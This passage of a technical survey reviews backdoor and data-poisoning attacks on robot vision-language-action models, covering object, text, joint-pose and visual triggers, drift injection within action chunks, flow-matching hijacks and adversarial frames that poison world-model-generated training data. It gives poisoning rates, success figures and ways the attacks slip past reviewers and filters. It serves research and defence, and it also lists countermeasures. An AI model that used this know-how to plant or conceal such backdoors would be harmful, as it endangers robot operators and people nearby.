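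### Sending the robot after another object

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents GoBA, an attack whose trigger is an object that the robot picks up. GoBA also needs access only to the training data. Using the LIBERO simulator, human operators recorded new demonstrations in which a box with a toxic warning label stands among the groceries. The instruction is still, for example, to put the alphabet soup in the basket, but the arm picks up the box and puts it on the right side of the table.

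Because a failed task reveals so little, Zhou and colleagues sorted the outcomes into three levels. At level 1 the arm touches nothing. At level 2 it goes for the attacker's object but fails to grasp it or to put it in the right place. Level 3 is the complete attack. With 10% of the training episodes poisoned, averages over four LIBERO suites were as follows:

| Model | Instructed task failed | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
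|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenVLA | 98.9% | 2.5% | 37.2% | 58.4% |

Both models failed equally often under the attack, but the levels show that OpenVLA often reached for the box and then fumbled. Neither model lost notable performance when the trigger was absent.

Part of the gap probably reflects ordinary skill, since a backdoor cannot make a model better at handling objects. An unattacked OpenVLA completes between 54% and 88% of its normal tasks, depending on the suite, while π0 completes 85% to 99%. Skill also mattered when Zhou and colleagues replaced the trigger with a knife, the hardest of their objects to grasp. OpenVLA then completed the attack in only 25.6% of rollouts and tried but failed in 59.0%. Level-3 success varied between 62% and 77% with the colour of the trigger's packaging, while its size had little effect.

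The number of poisoned demonstrations mattered much more. In a separate experiment, level-3 success was 84.9% with 10% of the data poisoned, 66.5% with 2% and 22.9% with 1%. LIBERO has 50 unpoisoned demonstrations per task, so 2% is one poisoned demonstration per task. At 1%, only five of the ten tasks received one, and the trigger worked only on those, so the overall average of 22.9% corresponds to about 46% on those five. The model had evidently tied the behaviour to particular scenes or instructions rather than learning "fetch the trigger object" as a general rule. On this evidence, a contributor who poisons recordings of one task would have little influence on the others.

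A person should be able to spot these demonstrations fairly easily, since the arm visibly fails to follow the instruction. But reviewing thousands of videos takes a lot of work, so Zhou and colleagues tried a simple filter that checks only where the arm stops. The filter separated clean and poisoned episodes perfectly when the attacker's trajectory ended in a new place, but failed when the arm put the wrong object into the right basket. That version of the attack was almost as effective as the original.

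All of these experiments took place in simulation. *TMT* (2026) later planted GoBA in π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, with four pick-and-place tasks, to test a detector. The detector caught every triggered rollout on the arm, but in simulation it caught only 83% of GoBA's and 74% of DropVLA's. Because *TMT* mainly measures detection, two other studies give better evidence of how often a robot reaches the attacker's goal on real hardware.

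### Replacing the whole task

BackdoorVLA, which Li and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, replaces the recorded movements in some episodes with those of another task. The trigger combines an object in the scene with a phrase in the instruction. An attack counts as successful only if the robot carries out the entire target sequence. With 4% of the data poisoned, the average success rate across four LIBERO suites was 75% on OpenVLA and 52% on SpatialVLA, a model that adds three-dimensional position information to the image features. For π0-fast, Li and colleagues report both 43% and 48% for what appears to be the same setting, and only 48% fits their overall average of 58.4%.

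Success varied widely by suite, averaging 81.5% on the object suite but 28% on LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks. A larger adapter improved both the attack and normal performance, so a user who chooses a smaller one to reduce the risk also gets worse normal performance.

The attack's success first rose with the number of training steps and then declined, probably because the model kept adjusting to the far more numerous clean examples. This suggests that repeated passes over the data favour the attacker only up to a point.

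Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reduced the poisoned share to 1%. They replaced five of LIBERO-Spatial's 500 demonstrations with recordings of the arm picking up a cup and placing it on a plate. OpenVLA-OFT then completed this sequence in 86.4% of rollouts when the cup, which served as the trigger, was present, and it completed 95.2% of normal tasks without the cup. Across four models and four suites, the attack reached its goal in 78.2% of rollouts. GoBA and BackdoorVLA, which Huang and colleagues adapted to the same targets and poisoning rate, averaged 13.0% and 15.5%.

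Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has full access to the model and controls its fine-tuning, which is much more power than a volunteer who uploads recordings has. The attacker first adjusts the trigger object's appearance, size and position until the frozen model responds to it strongly. The attacker then trains two adapters, one that only clean demonstrations can change and one that only poisoned demonstrations can change, and merges both into the model's weights. The user receives a single model with no suspicious extra part.

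The separate adapters address a conflict between the clean and poisoned data. At each training step, the two kinds of data would change the weights differently, and the cosine between these changes is negative when a step that helps one task harms the other. The clean data usually has the greater effect because there are 495 clean demonstrations and only five poisoned ones. The cosine was negative in 68% of cases with one shared adapter, and in 38% with separate adapters and the accompanying corrections.

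The trigger's design contributed more than the separate adapters. The full training method reached 20.4% with an unadjusted object as the trigger, while a single shared adapter reached 68.8% with the adjusted object. An outsider can adjust a trigger on a downloaded copy of a public base model without controlling the victim's training. The experiments do not show how well that would work, because the attacker always ran the training as well.

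The comparison with the older attacks is somewhat uneven because, on OpenVLA-OFT, Huang and colleagues started from a model that had already learned the clean tasks, while GoBA and BackdoorVLA started from OpenVLA's general weights. This may explain part of the difference in normal performance, but it is less likely to explain why one attack reaches its goal five times as often as the others.

The backdoor also worked on tasks that had no poisoned demonstrations, unlike GoBA's at 1% poisoning. The five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten tasks, and Huang and colleagues tested all ten equally often. Even if the attack always succeeded on those five, it must have succeeded in at least 73% of rollouts on the other five to average 86.4%.

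### Results on real arms

Li and colleagues trained two backdoored versions of π0-fast for the Franka arm. Contrary to the instructions they were given, one moved a piece of toy food to a plate and the other threw it into a bin. The two models reached the attacker's goal in 50% of trials on average and completed 60% of normal tasks.

Huang and colleagues used π0.5 on a six-jointed PiPER arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. When a blue cup was on the table, the robot put the cup on a white plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its instructed task in 72. Without the cup, the robot completed its task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a model without the backdoor.

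In both studies, the robot reached the attacker's goal nearly as often as it completed its ordinary tasks. The robot's general skill at handling objects seems to limit how often the attack succeeds. In Huang and colleagues' longest task, moving a toy apple to a bowl and then to a tray, the robot succeeded in 30% of trials without the trigger. With the trigger, it completed the shorter hijacked task in 70% of trials. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

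DropVLA's 20% result on the Franka arm probably reflects the model's failure to recognise the trigger. General clumsiness can't explain it, since opening a gripper takes no skill.

### Why a long sequence is harder to plant than one action

DropVLA needed only one poisoned episode to make the robot open its gripper almost every time. With five poisoned episodes, GoBA and BackdoorVLA rarely made the robot complete a pick-and-place sequence. One reason is that every step of the carrying phase in a DropVLA episode teaches the model the same response, so a single episode supplies dozens of examples. In a demonstration of a whole task, the correct movement changes from step to step, and each stage provides few examples.

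Errors also accumulate. If a robot has a 90% chance of completing each of five stages, it has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of completing all five. The true figure can be lower, because a slightly misplaced grasp leads to camera images that were not in the few poisoned demonstrations. The model may then revert to the behavior it learned from the clean demonstrations. By contrast, an attack that opens the gripper takes effect immediately, and Xu and colleagues found that the gripper did not close again.

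Huang and colleagues divided each attempt into approach, grasp, lift, release and stable placement to measure where the sequences broke down. At 1% poisoning, all the attacks nearly always brought the arm to the trigger object, but they were less reliable at making it finish the wrong task. On OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA's success rate fell 50 percentage points between lifting and releasing the object, and BackdoorVLA's fell 45 between release and stable placement.

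A further difficulty is that a model that sees only the current image must infer from it how far the task has progressed. Zhou and colleagues showed this by accident when they put extra copies of the trigger, a packet of cookies, on the table. With two copies added, one of them close to the original, the rate of complete attacks fell from 62% to 27%. The arm often picked up the right packet and then stopped moving. They think this happened because another packet made it look as if the object still lay on the table, so the model never went on to the placing stage.

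### Text triggers and visual triggers

The results of DropVLA and the SmolVLA experiment seem to conflict on how reliably words work as triggers. In DropVLA, Xu and colleagues used only an everyday adverb in the instruction as the trigger. The attack succeeded in 100% of tests with 5% of the episodes poisoned, 66.7% with 1.25% and 31.2% with 0.31%. They concluded that text triggers are unreliable when poisoned data are scarce. On SmolVLA, however, a trigger word stopped the arm every time with only three of 323 episodes (0.9%) poisoned.

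The averages are misleading because a model either learned the word almost perfectly or did not learn it at all, depending on the random seed. The 31.2% comes from three training runs with a standard deviation of 53.1, which fits results of 92.5%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The 66.7% has a standard deviation of 57.3, which fits two runs at or near 100% and one near zero. Pallakonda and colleagues saw similar jumps in language models close to the threshold.

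Chance alone could account for the disagreement. About a third of DropVLA's runs learned the word from one episode, and about two thirds learned it from five. If the success rate for three episodes falls between these, a single run would succeed about half the time, and Bühler and Schutera made only one run. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate these probabilities well.

Several real differences could also matter:

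| | DropVLA, text only | SmolVLA experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenVLA-OFT, about 7 billion weights | SmolVLA, 450 million weights |
| Word | An everyday adverb | An invented word |
| Forced behaviour | Gripper opens, other movements unchanged | Whole arm holds a fixed pose |
| Word appears in the test | Once the object is in the air | From the start |
| Counted as success | Gripper opens within 0.05 s | Task not completed in 30 s |
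| Poisoned episodes | 1, about 5 or about 22 of 432 | 1 or 3, added to 320 |
| Training runs per setting | 3 | 1 |

The choice of model is the most plausible of these explanations. SmolVLA depends heavily on its instruction, while some versions of OpenVLA can perform many of their tasks without one. Xu and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA-OFT learns to rely on images because training images vary far more than training instructions.

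The forced behaviour may also matter. DropVLA gives the training a weaker signal than a frozen arm does, because it changes one number in seven during about half of the episode, while a frozen arm changes every number in every recorded movement.

The difference in scoring explains less. Unfamiliar words easily disrupt SmolVLA even without poisoning, which inflates the result with one poisoned episode. But with three poisoned episodes, the model had learned the attacker's pose.

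It is not known whether it matters if the trigger word is common or invented. Xu and colleagues compared an adverb, a connecting word, a non-word and a whole sentence, and all four worked in more than 99% of tests, but the dot was also present. When they tested a model trained with both triggers, success fell to 1% without the dot and stayed at 100% without the word. The model had learned to respond only to the dot, so the comparison can't be used to judge the choice of word.

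Li and colleagues found the opposite ranking. For BackdoorVLA, with 4% of the data poisoned, text alone was the best trigger on every model:

| Model | Object only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 50.4% | 86.4% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 46.8% | 58.7% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 41.5% | 55.0% | 48.2% |

The two studies use different kinds of visual trigger. DropVLA's dot has the same pixels in the same place every time, so it is as constant as a word. BackdoorVLA's trigger is an object in the scene, and its appearance changes with the camera's view. *BEAT*, which plants object triggers in robot agents built on vision-language models, states that objects are harder to implant than text because their appearance varies with viewpoint and lighting.

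When Li and colleagues repeated DropVLA with its original dot, the dot did slightly better than the word on OpenVLA (97.0% against 94.5%) and slightly worse on π0-fast. The word did clearly better only on SpatialVLA (95.0% against 73.8%). Text triggers are therefore reliable at this poisoning rate in both studies, which disagree only about smaller amounts of poisoned data.

The training tasks also seem to influence the ranking. In LIBERO's goal suite, the same objects are in the same places for every task, so only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. On this suite, OpenVLA responded to BackdoorVLA's text trigger in 100% of tests and to its object trigger in 5.3%. This supports Xu and colleagues' explanation, since a model that depends on the instruction should also be sensitive to a strange word in it. π0-fast fits the pattern less well, as it completed the attack in only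 11.7% of tests on the goal suite with the text trigger and 2.2% with the object trigger.

A fairly small experiment could settle most of this by training both SmolVLA and OpenVLA-OFT on the same clean episodes and using the same trigger word to force either the frozen pose or the opened gripper. If the word works with both behaviours on SmolVLA and with neither on OpenVLA-OFT, the difference is due to the model. If it works on both models but only for the frozen pose, the difference is due to the behaviour. Each of the four combinations would need at least ten training runs at each of one, three, five and twenty poisoned episodes, and the results should give the share of runs that learn the backdoor rather than the average success rate. The tests should also include a second unfamiliar word as a control.

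## Triggers in the robot's own position and motion

Objects, drawn marks and unusual words can act as triggers in any model that takes images or text, but attacks on robots can also exploit the robot's position and motion. Many VLAs read the angles of the arm's joints, so a pose can be a trigger. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arm's pose at the start of a task. Two other attacks, SilentDrift and FlowHijack, use visual triggers but cause harm by interfering with how VLAs turn their predictions into continuous motion.

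### How a pose becomes a cue

An arm with six joints outputs six angles. The state encoder, a small part of the VLA, converts them into a feature vector, which the model combines with the image and the instruction. Training can then link a movement to a pattern of joint angles, just as it can link a movement to a word. Li and colleagues note in their survey that some VLAs lack this input and work from images alone.

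Joint angles are a more consistent trigger than an object on the table. A mug's appearance changes with lighting and viewing angle, but a joint at 30 degrees gives nearly the same reading in any room. Robots also tend to start every task from the same rest pose, so clean demonstrations rarely include other starting poses and do little to teach the model how to behave from them.

Models can depend heavily on readings of the robot's own position. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The model succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none at 72 or 90 cm. When the researchers corrected the position readings for the new table height, it succeeded in all 30 trials at both. The images had contained enough information for the task, but the model had memorised which movement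 goes with which arm position. This model had not been poisoned, but a backdoor in the joint angles exploits the same dependence on position readings.

Checking prompts cannot reveal such a trigger, because the instruction does not change. Checking images is nearly as useless, because the scene contains no foreign object. The camera may show the arm's altered pose, but an observer would have to know the usual pose precisely to notice a small shift. Guo and colleagues used a search program to find small shifts that a stand-in model could still learn. Their description of the search is probably incomplete, because the reported settings would require about 20,000 training steps a second on one graphics card.

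### State Backdoor on a real arm

Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter training recordings but knows nothing about the victim's model or training. The attack also requires someone to set the arm's starting pose later. They used the SO-101, the same low-cost arm as in the SmolVLA experiment, and collected 100 recordings for each of five tasks: putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. They poisoned 10% of the data. They tested five models: SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA and two lighter imitation-learning models, ACT and Diffusion Policy.

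The figures below are averages over the five tasks. Attack success rate here means the share of triggered trials in which the attack made the task fail.

| Model | Normal success, unpoisoned | Normal success, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6% | 81.3% | 95.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolVLA | 91.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| π0 | 98.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
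| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 91.8% | 94.2% |

The attack success rate was above 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, and 89.5% in the other. Guo and colleagues report 100 trials per task, which would give whole-number percentages. Most of their percentages are not whole numbers, so they presumably averaged several sets of trials.

They also tested BadVLA on the same arm, where its visible trigger caused failure in only 54% to 76% of trials. In the LIBERO simulator, the two attacks had similar success rates, mostly between 80% and 90%. This pattern supports their argument that real lighting and camera angles weaken visual triggers but do not affect joint readings.

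The poisoned recordings pair the unusual starting pose with movements that are wrong in a consistent way. On SmolVLA, this gave an average attack success rate of 90.5%, compared with 71.0% for random movements. Random movements also reduced normal success from 90.8% to 75.5%. They have no pattern for the model to learn. As with DropVLA, however, the commands in a poisoned recording contradict the motion in its video, and a program could detect this mismatch.

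It is unclear why the attack lasts long enough to ruin the task, since the arm leaves its starting pose as soon as it moves. It is also unclear which angles the model reads, because Guo and colleagues' formulas give it the starting angles in one place and the current angles in another. If it reads the current angles, the first action chunk may take the arm so far off course that it cannot recover.

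The OpenVLA result is also puzzling, because that model does not read joint angles directly. To test this kind of trigger in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) had to write the angles into OpenVLA's text instruction. Guo and colleagues do not explain how OpenVLA received the pose. They may have added an input, or the model may have recognised the altered arm in the camera image, which would make the trigger visual.

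### How much of the failure comes from the pose itself?

An unusual starting pose can make an unpoisoned model fail. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed only the arm's starting pose in simulation. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 37.2%. π0 therefore failed about 93% of the time without any backdoor, close to the 95% that Guo and colleagues count as successful attacks on the same model.

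The two figures are not directly comparable, since Guo and colleagues deliberately kept their shift small and used different tasks. But they report no result for an unpoisoned model starting from the trigger pose, a control that would have shown how many failures the poisoning caused.

Their definition of success also makes the simulation results hard to interpret. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the poisoned ACT model completed 48.3% of trials without the trigger, so it failed in 51.7%. Its attack success rate was 45.7%. If this figure counts every failure with the trigger present, the model failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it. If it counts only failures that the attack caused, the researchers do not describe how they identified them.

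Two other results are better evidence of a real backdoor. Guo and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owner could use a pose trigger as a watermark to prove that someone had trained on the data. They tested trained models in several candidate poses and ranked the poses by how closely each model's response matched the planted behaviour. The correct pose ranked first in 97.3% of cases. If the models were merely confused by unfamiliar poses, the correct one would not consistently rank first.

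Syeda and Elmahallawy repeated the attack on SmolVLA with two public sets of recordings from the SO-100, the SO-101's predecessor, and poisoned 20% of the episodes. They counted the attack as successful only if the model's first predicted movement was close to the one the attacker chose. This happened in 86% of test frames from one dataset and 74% from the other, but in only 1% of clean frames. A model that was merely sensitive to altered inputs would rarely produce the attacker's movement, so the model must have learned it. They fed the altered angles directly into the model and did not run it on a physical arm.

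The experiments show that a VLA can learn to respond to joint angles, but the figures above 90% probably include some failures that any unusual pose would cause. This also helps an attacker, because an owner who traces a failure to an odd starting pose can attribute the failure to the pose itself rather than to an attack.

Newer models differ widely in how well they handle changed starting poses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a success rate of 96.75% on standard LIBERO but 60.77% with changed starting poses. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) kept a 96.2% success rate under such changes. A high failure rate from one particular pose would be much stronger evidence of a backdoor in a model this robust than in a less robust one.

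Researchers have also begun to combine pose with other cues: Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks make a backdoor depend on several conditions at once.

### How small errors add up within an action chunk

A robot that carries out a whole action chunk before its next query does not use new camera images in the meantime. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, exploit this gap in models that express each movement as a displacement from the current position. If the attack adds a small error δ to each displacement, the hand ends the chunk off target by

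total error = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

where K is the number of movements in the chunk. In their example, an error of 1 mm per movement over 50 movements puts the hand 5 cm off target, enough to miss many objects. Over the eight movements of OpenVLA-OFT's chunk, the same error would come to 8 mm. If each command instead named an absolute position, a 1 mm error would leave the hand 1 mm off target however long the chunk was.

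Many robots average overlapping predictions to make the motion smoother, but averaging does not remove an error that all the predictions share. Random errors in four predictions partly cancel, and their average is typically half as large as a single error. If all four predictions are off by 1 mm in the same direction, the average is also off by 1 mm. Xu, Shang and colleagues show this mathematically but do not test it.

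Their attack needs access only to the training data. They poisoned one episode per LIBERO task, or 2% of the data, by adding a small coloured patch to the images and a gradual drift to the actions as the gripper approached the object. They trained π0 and VLA-Adapter, a model with half a billion weights. They define the attack success rate as the relative drop in task success when the trigger appears:

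| Model | Normal success, unpoisoned | Normal success, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

With the trigger present, both models therefore completed about 7% of their tasks. The researchers do not report how an unpoisoned model reacts to the patch, although a mark on the image could cause some failures by itself. All the tests were in simulation.

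The drift starts gradually only to avoid detection, since an abrupt offset of the same size worked about as well. A gripper that suddenly opens or an arm that jerks sideways is easy to notice, but a near miss looks like a normal mistake. Xu, Shang and colleagues conclude that neither human reviewers nor motion sensors would notice the drift. They support this with example images and motion curves rather than a measured detection rate, and the drift in their experiments was nominally six times as large as the 5 cm in their illustration.

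When Syeda and Elmahallawy tried SilentDrift on SmolVLA with the same 2% of poisoned data, its attack success rate was 0% on both datasets, although the trigger measurably changed the predicted movements. They judged success mainly by the first predicted movement, which is a poor test for an attack that starts gradually. The result is still a reason to doubt that one poisoned episode per task is enough on every model.

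### Changing the direction of a flow-matching model

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, attacks the way flow-matching models generate movement. Such a model turns noise into an action in steps. It predicts a direction at each step, and all these directions together form its vector field. OpenVLA chooses among discrete bins, so an attack can train it to prefer a different bin. Attacks that work by exchanging tokens can't be used on a flow-matching model because it has no bins.

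In training, the attacker has to change the direction the model learns. In the earlier example, the direction from the random start of −0.6 to the correct value of 0.4 was 1.0. If the attacker wants the model to output −0.2 whenever the trigger is visible, the model has to learn the direction −0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.4. Ten steps, each covering a tenth of that difference, then lead from −0.6 to −0.2.

This limits only some of the older attacks. Altering the recorded movement also changes the direction the network is trained to predict, because that direction is calculated from the movement. GoBA, for example, alters only the demonstrations and works very well on π0. Ordinary data poisoning therefore transfers, although An and colleagues are right that attacks on tokens do not transfer directly.

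FlowHijack requires much more access than GoBA. The attacker fine-tunes the model with extra loss terms and publishes the result as an improved version. One term trains the model to predict vectors in the attacker's direction early in the path from noise to action. Another keeps the size of the predicted vectors close to normal so that the arm does not move suspiciously fast.

An and colleagues' explanation that the later steps amplify the early error is incomplete. In the example, five steps in the attacker's direction lead from −0.6 to −0.4. If the network then pointed to the correct value again, it would predict a direction of (0.4 + 0.4) ∕ 0.5 = 1.6, and the remaining five steps would end at exactly the correct value, 0.4. More likely, the network continues towards the attacker's movement because it is never trained to return to the correct one while the trigger is visible. The early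 steps may also determine the broad plan and the later ones only refine it, as An and colleagues also mention. When they altered only the very beginning of the path, the attack success rate was just 24%, which is consistent with either explanation.

They tested the attack on π0 in LIBERO with 10% of the data poisoned. The triggers were a white square, an object in an unusual state, such as an upside-down cup, and a change in the background. One version of the attack moves the arm to a fixed pose and the other adds a small offset to each movement. For comparison, they adapted BadVLA to flow matching. The table shows the share of triggered tasks that failed, averaged over four suites:

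| Trigger | Adapted BadVLA | FlowHijack, fixed pose | FlowHijack, small offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.8% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| State of an object | 38.9% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Background change | 41.3% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

BadVLA trains the backbone to represent images with and without the trigger as differently as possible. This works for a white square but gives poor results with subtle triggers, such as an upside-down cup. An and colleagues' explanation is that a backbone trained to recognise cups in any position represents upright and upside-down cups similarly. With FlowHijack, which trains the movement directly, the upside-down cup caused failure in over 95% of tests on one suite, compared with only about 10% for a cup that stood upright or lay on its side.

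The averages combine very different results across suites, from 57.8% to 100% for FlowHijack with the two subtle triggers. Success on tasks without a trigger fell by at most 6.1 percentage points. After 10,000 further training steps on clean data, the fixed-pose version still caused failure in 67.7% of triggered tasks on one suite and 55.6% on another. An and colleagues also ran the attack on a real Franka arm with ten tasks. They describe two cases in which the gripper closed on empty air, but give no success rates.

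### Who could set off these attacks

Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician, who has a legitimate reason to move the joints and reset the arm. This is plausible, since factories and warehouses usually admit only staff, and a visual trigger would also need someone inside. But the attack requires access to the data before training, to poison it, and to the robot afterwards, to set the pose. A technician could damage the robot in simpler ways, so the backdoor's main attraction is that resetting an arm looks like normal work and leaves nothing behind.

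Changing the starting pose stored in the control software would have the same effect without a visit to the robot, and could affect many robots that share the setting.

Nobody has measured how often a trigger pose occurs by accident. The rate depends mostly on how closely the arm has to match the pose. Suppose a careless user leaves each of six joints anywhere within 10 degrees of its usual angle, independently, and the backdoor responds only when every joint is within 2 degrees of a trigger pose well inside that range. The chance is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 15,600 starts. If the backdoor tolerates 5 degrees, the chance rises to 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, and the owner would soon see unexplained failures. These figures are only a rough guide because real joint errors often occur together, for example after a faulty calibration. A model that takes the current joint angles as input might also respond if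 the arm passes through the trigger pose during a task.

Other body signals are even noisier. *StepTrigger* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) used the foot pressure of a simulated four-legged robot as a trigger. Walls, collisions and uneven steps also produce unusual pressure, so the researchers had to train the model to ignore them. It ignored them in 92.5% of cases and responded to the real trigger, a patch of rough ground, in 76.25%.

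An attacker using SilentDrift or FlowHijack doesn't need access to the robot's joints. With SilentDrift, the attacker has to alter the camera image during the approach or, if the result holds outside simulation, place a similar mark in view. FlowHijack's triggers are easier to arrange because anyone in a kitchen can turn a cup upside down, but this can also happen by accident.

### Simple controls

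Researchers have tested only a few of the obvious precautions:

| Control | Main target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model before every movement | SilentDrift | Tested in simulation: attack success rate fell to 56.1% |
| Use shorter chunks near objects | SilentDrift | Proposed, not tested |
| Reject movements that end more than 10 cm from the goal | FlowHijack | Tested in simulation: from 100% to 17.8% for the fixed pose, but only to 82.2% for the small offset |
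| Compress the camera images | State Backdoor | Tested: 86% remained at half the image quality, and normal success fell sharply |
| Return to a fixed pose and check the joint angles | State Backdoor | Inferred |
| Remove the joint-angle input or add noise to it | State Backdoor | Inferred from tests on unpoisoned models |
| Limit speed and acceleration | Abrupt movements | Inferred |
| Limit the workspace | Movements that leave the permitted area | Inferred |

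A fixed homing pose is probably the easiest protection against State Backdoor. The robot would return to the same pose before each task, and the software would refuse to start if the joint readings differed from a stored reference. The technician must not be able to change the reference, or an attacker could replace it with the trigger pose. The check should also use the same readings the model receives, so it catches a false calibration as well as a real shift in the pose.

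Removing the joint angles from the model's input would remove the cue. Without this input, Zhao and colleagues' model still completed its pen task in all 30 trials at the original table height. With the table at 90 cm, it succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, and in 29 of 30 with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist. Adding noise to the height reading also reduced the model's dependence on it, with 24 successes at 72 cm and 11 at 90 cm. No one has tested either change against a backdoor, and a model without joint input might still recognise the pose in the camera image.

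Querying the model before every movement gives it a chance to correct an error before the error grows. SilentDrift's success rate still stayed above 50%, probably because the model drifts again at each query while the trigger is present. Frequent queries also slow the robot down, which Xu, Shang and colleagues consider impractical for real-time control. They suggest shortening the chunks only when the gripper is close to an object, but this would require an additional monitor to detect when that happens, and a sensitive monitor would interrupt normal work.

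Speed limits would help mainly against attacks that don't disguise their motion. In one example, FlowHijack produced speeds about three times the normal peak without the loss term that disguises its motion, but stayed close to normal speed when that term was included. Workspace limits can keep the arm away from people and walls, but they wouldn't stop a gripper from closing 5 cm beside a cup, because it would still be inside the permitted area.

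## Poisoning through synthetic training data

Most of the attacks described so far leave the harmful movements in the recordings, where a careful check could find them. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha et al., 2026) describes an attack in which every recording shows a robot doing its job safely. The harmful movements appear only when a developer uses the recordings to generate more training data with a world model, a generative model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see. Rathbun and colleagues used this method to plant a working backdoor in a simple simulated agent. For VLAs, they generated unsafe training videos but did not train a robot on them.

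### Why developers generate training data

A person has to record every teleoperated demonstration, and a new task or room usually needs new ones. World models can generate more demonstrations from a small collection. In *DreamGen*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video generator on recordings of the robot they wanted to train. They gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it produced a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A video contains no movement commands, so a second network, an inverse dynamics model, estimated the movements that lead from one frame to the next. They then trained the robot's model on the videos and the estimated movements. With 10 to 25 real recordings per task, adding generated ones raised the average success rate from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on an SO-100.

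Generated data can replace human demonstrations. In *Grounded-Dreamer*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on 50 generated demonstrations for each of seven tasks on a real Franka arm. The model succeeded in 55% of trials on average, compared with 64% when trained on the same number of human demonstrations. They used NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, the same video model that Rathbun and colleagues attacked.

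These two projects use text-conditioned world models, which turn an image and an instruction into a whole video. An action-conditioned world model takes an image and a movement and predicts what happens next, so it can serve as a simulator. A robot's model can practise inside it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. *WoVR+* (2026) trains VLAs this way, including for real robots. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes synthetic data as the near-term use of NVIDIA's newer model and training environments as the long-term use.

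The output of a text-conditioned model is easier to check than that of an action-conditioned model, because it is a set of videos that a developer can inspect before training starts. An action-conditioned model makes its predictions one step at a time during training, and normally nobody looks at them.

### Safe recordings, unsafe output

The attacker in this scenario supplies teleoperation data. They can make only small colour shifts to the camera frames, leaving the recorded actions unchanged, and do not control the developer's prompts, rewards or training code. A developer who trained directly on these recordings would get a safe robot. The risk arises when the developer uses the altered frames as starting images for a world model.

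An altered frame acts as an adversarial image on the world model, and the videos or predictions the model generates from it become poisoned training data for the robot's model. Downloading a fresh copy of the world model would not help, because the attack is in the frame.

Checking the source recordings would reveal little, because the video, actions and instruction all agree. An audit of the dataset would have to detect the colour changes themselves. Rathbun and colleagues call these changes imperceptible, but they also describe their limits on the changes as relatively large, and they report no test with human viewers or an automatic detector. Their attack gets past checks on what the recordings show, but it may not get past others.

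The attacker also needs full access to the world model to calculate the changes. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this is realistic because few developers can train such a model themselves (training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 H100 processors), so most will use a public one. But developers often fine-tune the public model for their own robot first, and in the main video experiment, the attacker had access to the fine-tuned version. It is an open question whether changes calculated on the public model would still work on a private fine-tuned copy.

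The attack also requires the altered frames to reach the world model. Jang and colleagues took new photographs as starting images for their real robots, which would have prevented this attack. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used another generative model to edit starting images, varying the table, objects and lighting. Editing the images this way, or compressing or resizing the video, might destroy a calculated pattern of colour changes, but the attack experiments do not cover any of these.

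An attacker can instead tamper with the world model. *BadDreamer* (2026) plants a backdoor in a video model for autonomous driving. The poisoned training clips show a rider who is missing from the frames that follow, so the model learns to leave a visible rider out of its forecast (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026). The error carried over into driving decisions even though the component that chooses actions was trained only on clean examples. In simulation, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) alters the data used to fine-tune a world model. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that a compromised generator can produce many poisoned demonstrations, so it could be more damaging than a few altered frames. Unlike the altered frames, it would also leave traces in the model's weights.

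### Making the model follow another prompt

The first attack, Visual Prompt Hijacking, targets text-conditioned models. Cosmos-Predict 2.5 generates a video much as π0 generates a movement, and the direction it predicts at each step depends on the starting frames and the prompt. The attacker computes the directions the model would predict for a dangerous prompt, then searches for small changes to the frames that make it predict nearly the same directions for a harmless prompt. These changes don't add hidden writing to the frames. For example, a developer might ask for a video of a robot arm putting a toy train in a gift box and get one in which the arm picks up a bomb.

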